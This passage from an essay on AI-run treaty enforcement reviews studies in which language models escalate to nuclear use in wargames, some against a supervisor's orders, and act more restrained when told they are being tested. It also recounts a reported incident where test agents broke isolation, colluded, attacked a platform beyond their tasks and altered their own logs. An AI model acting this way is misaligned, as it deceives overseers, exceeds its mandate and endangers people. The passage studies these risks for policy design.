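The flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, shows how quickly such a process can run. A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. US securities and futures regulators reported that September that the fund's program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, although few of those trades were by anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

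The price of the futures fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes. The exchange's own safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

States have no equivalent of an exchange that could pause a dispute, and nobody can undo an attack on a data center. The trading programs also weren't retaliating, and many of them stopped trading when prices moved too far. A retaliation system is meant to keep acting even when that hurts the state using it. However, retaliation this fast is possible only with measures that software can carry out alone, such as cyberattacks or remote shutdowns of chips. A tariff takes effect only as goods reach the border, so a trade dispute leaves governments time to intervene.

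### Language models in simulated crises

A government might let a language model choose each response instead of fixing a multiple. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test. In each run, one model played all eight nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing daily from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study that found similar behavior in 12 newer ones. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem.

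A model's settings and instructions can greatly affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model. Making its output less random cut its average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling it to consider de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But the added instruction was fewer than 50 words long, so a similarly short one might make a system more aggressive, and a rival would have trouble detecting the change.

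In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

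At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which could destroy an entire country. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
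| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 options involved a concession, and no model ever chose one. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. These results are discouraging for a retaliation pact, which depends on the punished state backing down.

Some of these figures include accidents as if they were choices. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a milder move and the game made it more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents, or about 7 percent of all moves, and objects that Payne's totals include them without saying so. The accidents may be the most instructive part of the experiment for a treaty, because they occurred in 86 percent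 of the games and the other side could not tell them from deliberate attacks.

Deadlines also seemed to matter a lot. In games without one, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear posturing and lost every game against another model. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it used nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its games. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the story's. But treaties rely heavily on deadlines, and a system that seemed restrained in routine tests might act differently on the last day of an ultimatum.

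League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation depends more on the game's objectives than on the models. In their own wargame, two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute repeatedly avoided war when they set their own goals. When League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on training, because the texts that models learn from cover threats and resolve far more than ending a war or accepting defeat.

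If League and Dawson are right, the wording of a retaliation system's task could matter as much as the choice of model. A system told to "make B comply" might keep escalating until B does, while one told to "suspend chip deliveries for one month" has a defined point at which to stop.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests a game closer to the treaty game. In each period, models chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in the running example. Four models played 80 games under each set of rules.

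| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players, who know the game lasts 10 periods | 100% |
| Two players, length unknown, who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

These results match what the theory of repeated games predicts for a fixed end date. They also suggest that a communication channel helps even when promises aren't binding. But because the first attack ended the game, the results measure willingness to strike first, not what happens after a punishment. In two-player games with no known end date, most wars began in the first period, before either side had done anything to justify an attack.

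A retaliation system would also need to treat identical cases alike. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on thousands of variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, though each chose actual use less than 2 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer each time in 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

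The answers also changed with the country the model was advising. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31 percent for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since real states have different doctrines, but such a gap would be unacceptable in the enforcer of a treaty that promises its members equal treatment. When Touchent (2026) changed only the language of a game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often in Japanese than in English. American and Chinese systems might therefore enforce the same treaty differently, even if they worked from faithful translations.

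None of these experiments used a system that a government had built and configured for enforcement. They tested general-purpose models in invented crises, mostly with short menus of actions and no human staff. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often a real system would escalate, but good evidence that nobody should assume a model will be restrained or consistent. A simple rule tied to an electricity meter would have none of these problems, but it could not judge a difficult case.

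Testing the finished system might not show whether it would escalate, either. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including several released in 2026, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. This does not show that the models were deceiving anyone, but a treaty's inspectors want to know how a system behaves when nobody is inspecting it. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. He would use such games to find a system's faults, since a good result does not show that the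 system is safe.

### Agents that exceeded their task

Evidence from outside wargames came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some organized the work of hundreds of others. About 700 joined the attack, though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

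A retaliation system could have the same incentive. If its operators judge it by whether B returns to compliance, and no permitted penalty achieves that, it may look for one that its mandate forbids. The agents also altered parts of their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent appeared to have run one command but had actually run another. States that rely on a system's logs to prove it kept to its mandate would need logs the system cannot alter.

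The incident also weakens the assumption that separate systems will act independently. The agents came from one company and shared some of its infrastructure, so they had a communication channel that American and Chinese military systems would probably lack. A shared enforcer made of three monitors in one facility would be more vulnerable to collusion, because requiring two of three votes offers no protection if the monitors can agree beforehand. METR's account of the incident is incomplete. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI analysis of the records, and they acknowledge that this analysis was often unreliable.

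### Limits on retaliation

States could build limits into a retaliation system to keep an exchange from growing far. If each response is capped, the responses stop growing but the exchange continues. With a ratio of 1.2 and a cap of 20, the responses reach 20 at the fourth step and stay there. A cap on the total harm that a system may do in one dispute would eventually make it stop retaliating, although a rival that knows the cap might try to outlast it.

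A delay between responses doesn't change the ratio, but it gives people time to correct it. At one response a week, twenty responses take nearly five months, which is long enough to compare estimates of the harm. Requiring human approval is a stronger check, provided that the official has the time and evidence to refuse. But the official could also forgive a violation, and small penalties deter only if B thinks they are likely to follow, so requiring approval for them could do more harm than good. It might be better to let software impose a first penalty that is mild and reversible, and to require a person's approval for any increase.

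International law already sets limits for cases like these. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, describe when a state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation but are lawful because they respond to another state's breach. A doesn't need this justification to stop selling B chips it never promised, but suspending deliveries that the treaty guarantees is a countermeasure and has to meet several conditions.

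A must first call on B to comply, give notice of what it intends to do, and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end once B has met its obligations. It may not involve the threat or use of force, which rules out bombing a data center and the upper rungs of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction's escalation ladder. If B turns out to be innocent, A has itself broken the law.

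In 1978 an arbitration tribunal applied the proportionality rule to a dispute over Pan Am flights. France had stopped the airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States planned to bar some French flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the plan even though its economic effects might have been larger than those of France's action, because it also considered the principle at stake. Lawyers can make that kind of judgment, but software would need proportionality specified as a number.

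Choosing the ratio of retaliation to harm is hard because the restraint that prevents escalation also weakens deterrence. In the running example, a violation lasting one period gives B a gain of 2 and A a loss of 3. If A's system retaliates with 0.8 times the harm, B loses 2.4 one period later, equivalent to 2.16 now at a discount factor of 0.9, which barely deters B. If A detects only 80 percent of violations, B's expected loss falls to 1.73, less than its gain, so B cheats. A would need a ratio of about 0.93 to deter B. If both states used that ratio, retaliation would escalate if both overestimated harm by more than 8 percent.

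International law bars a state from taking countermeasures against a lawful countermeasure. If B's system obeyed this rule, the exchange would end after A's first response, whatever the ratio. But B's system must first determine whether A's response was lawful, and B may deny that it cheated. A common finding under divided enforcement would settle which act was the violation and which was the punishment. Without one, both systems could follow the rule and still escalate, because each would treat the other side as the violator.

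Because punishment must stop once B complies, B could cheat until the penalty arrives, return to compliance and keep what it gained. To prevent this, the Articles require a violator to repair the harm it caused and allow countermeasures to continue until it does. If B has to pay A 3 for every period of the violation and the discount factor is 0.9, B gains nothing by cheating as long as the payment is due within six periods. If detection takes four periods, only two remain for notice, negotiation and human approval. Charging interest of about 11 percent a period would remove this time limit, so a slow, lawful system can still deter an ordinary violation, though not one that leaves A unable to collect.

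### Treaty-following AI

Written limits are little use if a government can order its system to ignore them in a crisis. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their government's instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty. If A's leaders ordered such a system to double a penalty after B had complied and paid, it would refuse. If the idea proves workable, states could make promises about their agents' future behavior that other states could verify.

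The agent would have to interpret the treaty, including words such as "proportionate." The article considers having the agent apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, or having the treaty set its own rules and create a body to settle doubtful cases. The agent might have to delay a punishment while that body decided. The article also argues that a state should be legally responsible for what its treaty-following agents do, even if the agents are not legal persons. That would keep a government from dismissing an excessive punishment as a software error.

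A government could still give the forbidden task to a different agent or to its own officers. To rule out a second agent, inspectors would have to see which systems a rival's military was running, and the article acknowledges that intrusive monitoring is already a major obstacle to AI treaties. The agents in the Hugging Face attack recognized the limits of their tasks and exceeded them anyway, so the most important limits should not depend on the agent's judgment. For example, if the treaty allows A to suspend at most a tenth of B's chip licenses, the licensing system could reject any larger request from A's AI or government.

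### Attacking or resisting a shared enforcer

A shared enforcer removes the exchange of retaliation between two national systems, but it becomes a target itself. A state that fears the finished enforcer has the strongest reason to attack just before the enforcer becomes too powerful to stop. The enforcer's builders cannot convincingly promise how it will treat that state later, a commitment problem caused by the rapid shift of power.

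Suppose other states are building an enforcer and B cannot stop them by refusing to join. A fair enforcer is worth 30 to B and a captured one is worth nothing. Attacking the construction site reduces B's payoff by 5 and leaves every state with the arrangement it would have had without the enforcer. If that arrangement is a working retaliation pact worth 27, attacking leaves B with 22, so B attacks if it sees more than about a 27 percent chance of capture. If it is a permanent race worth 10, B attacks only if it sees more than about an 83 percent chance. An enforcer under construction is therefore at greater risk of attack when states have a tolerable alternative and need it less.

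B could attack the project by bribing an engineer or corrupting a batch of training data, which might do as much damage as a missile strike and take longer to discover. Handing over power in stages protects members from a faulty enforcer, but it also leaves the enforcer unable to defend itself for years, so the members would have to defend it with their own forces. Letting B inspect the project or halt it before completion would give B less reason to attack, though the right to halt it would also let B veto the project.

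Once the enforcer is running, a powerful member may refuse to accept punishment. It could expel inspectors, seize the enforcer's computers on its territory or threaten the members that supply them. The League of Nations faced such resistance after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Its members imposed economic sanctions but left out oil, partly because Mussolini had warned that an oil embargo would mean war. Italy conquered Ethiopia, and the League lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

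The governments that control an AI enforcer might be afraid of a leader like Mussolini, even though the AI would not be. If members with 30 percent of the votes can switch it off, the resisting state only has to frighten those members. If nobody can switch it off, it may keep raising the penalty against a state with nuclear weapons, and that state may prefer war to submission.

A larger penalty gives B more reason to resist. Suppose B loses 5 whenever it resists, and escapes the penalty with probability s. B then gains by resisting if s times the total penalty is more than 5. If the penalty is 18, which is B's loss from the permanent collapse of the cap in the running example, a 28 percent chance of success is enough. If the penalty is 4.5, B would lose by resisting even if it were certain to succeed. A shared enforcer would therefore face less resistance if it used mild penalties against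 great powers, as long as they were large enough to deter. It would still need a rule for what happens when B refuses a mild penalty. If the rule is to impose a harsher one, B will take that into account when it decides whether to resist. If the enforcer instead refers the case back to the members, it stays out of a war, but governments again decide whether to punish a great power.
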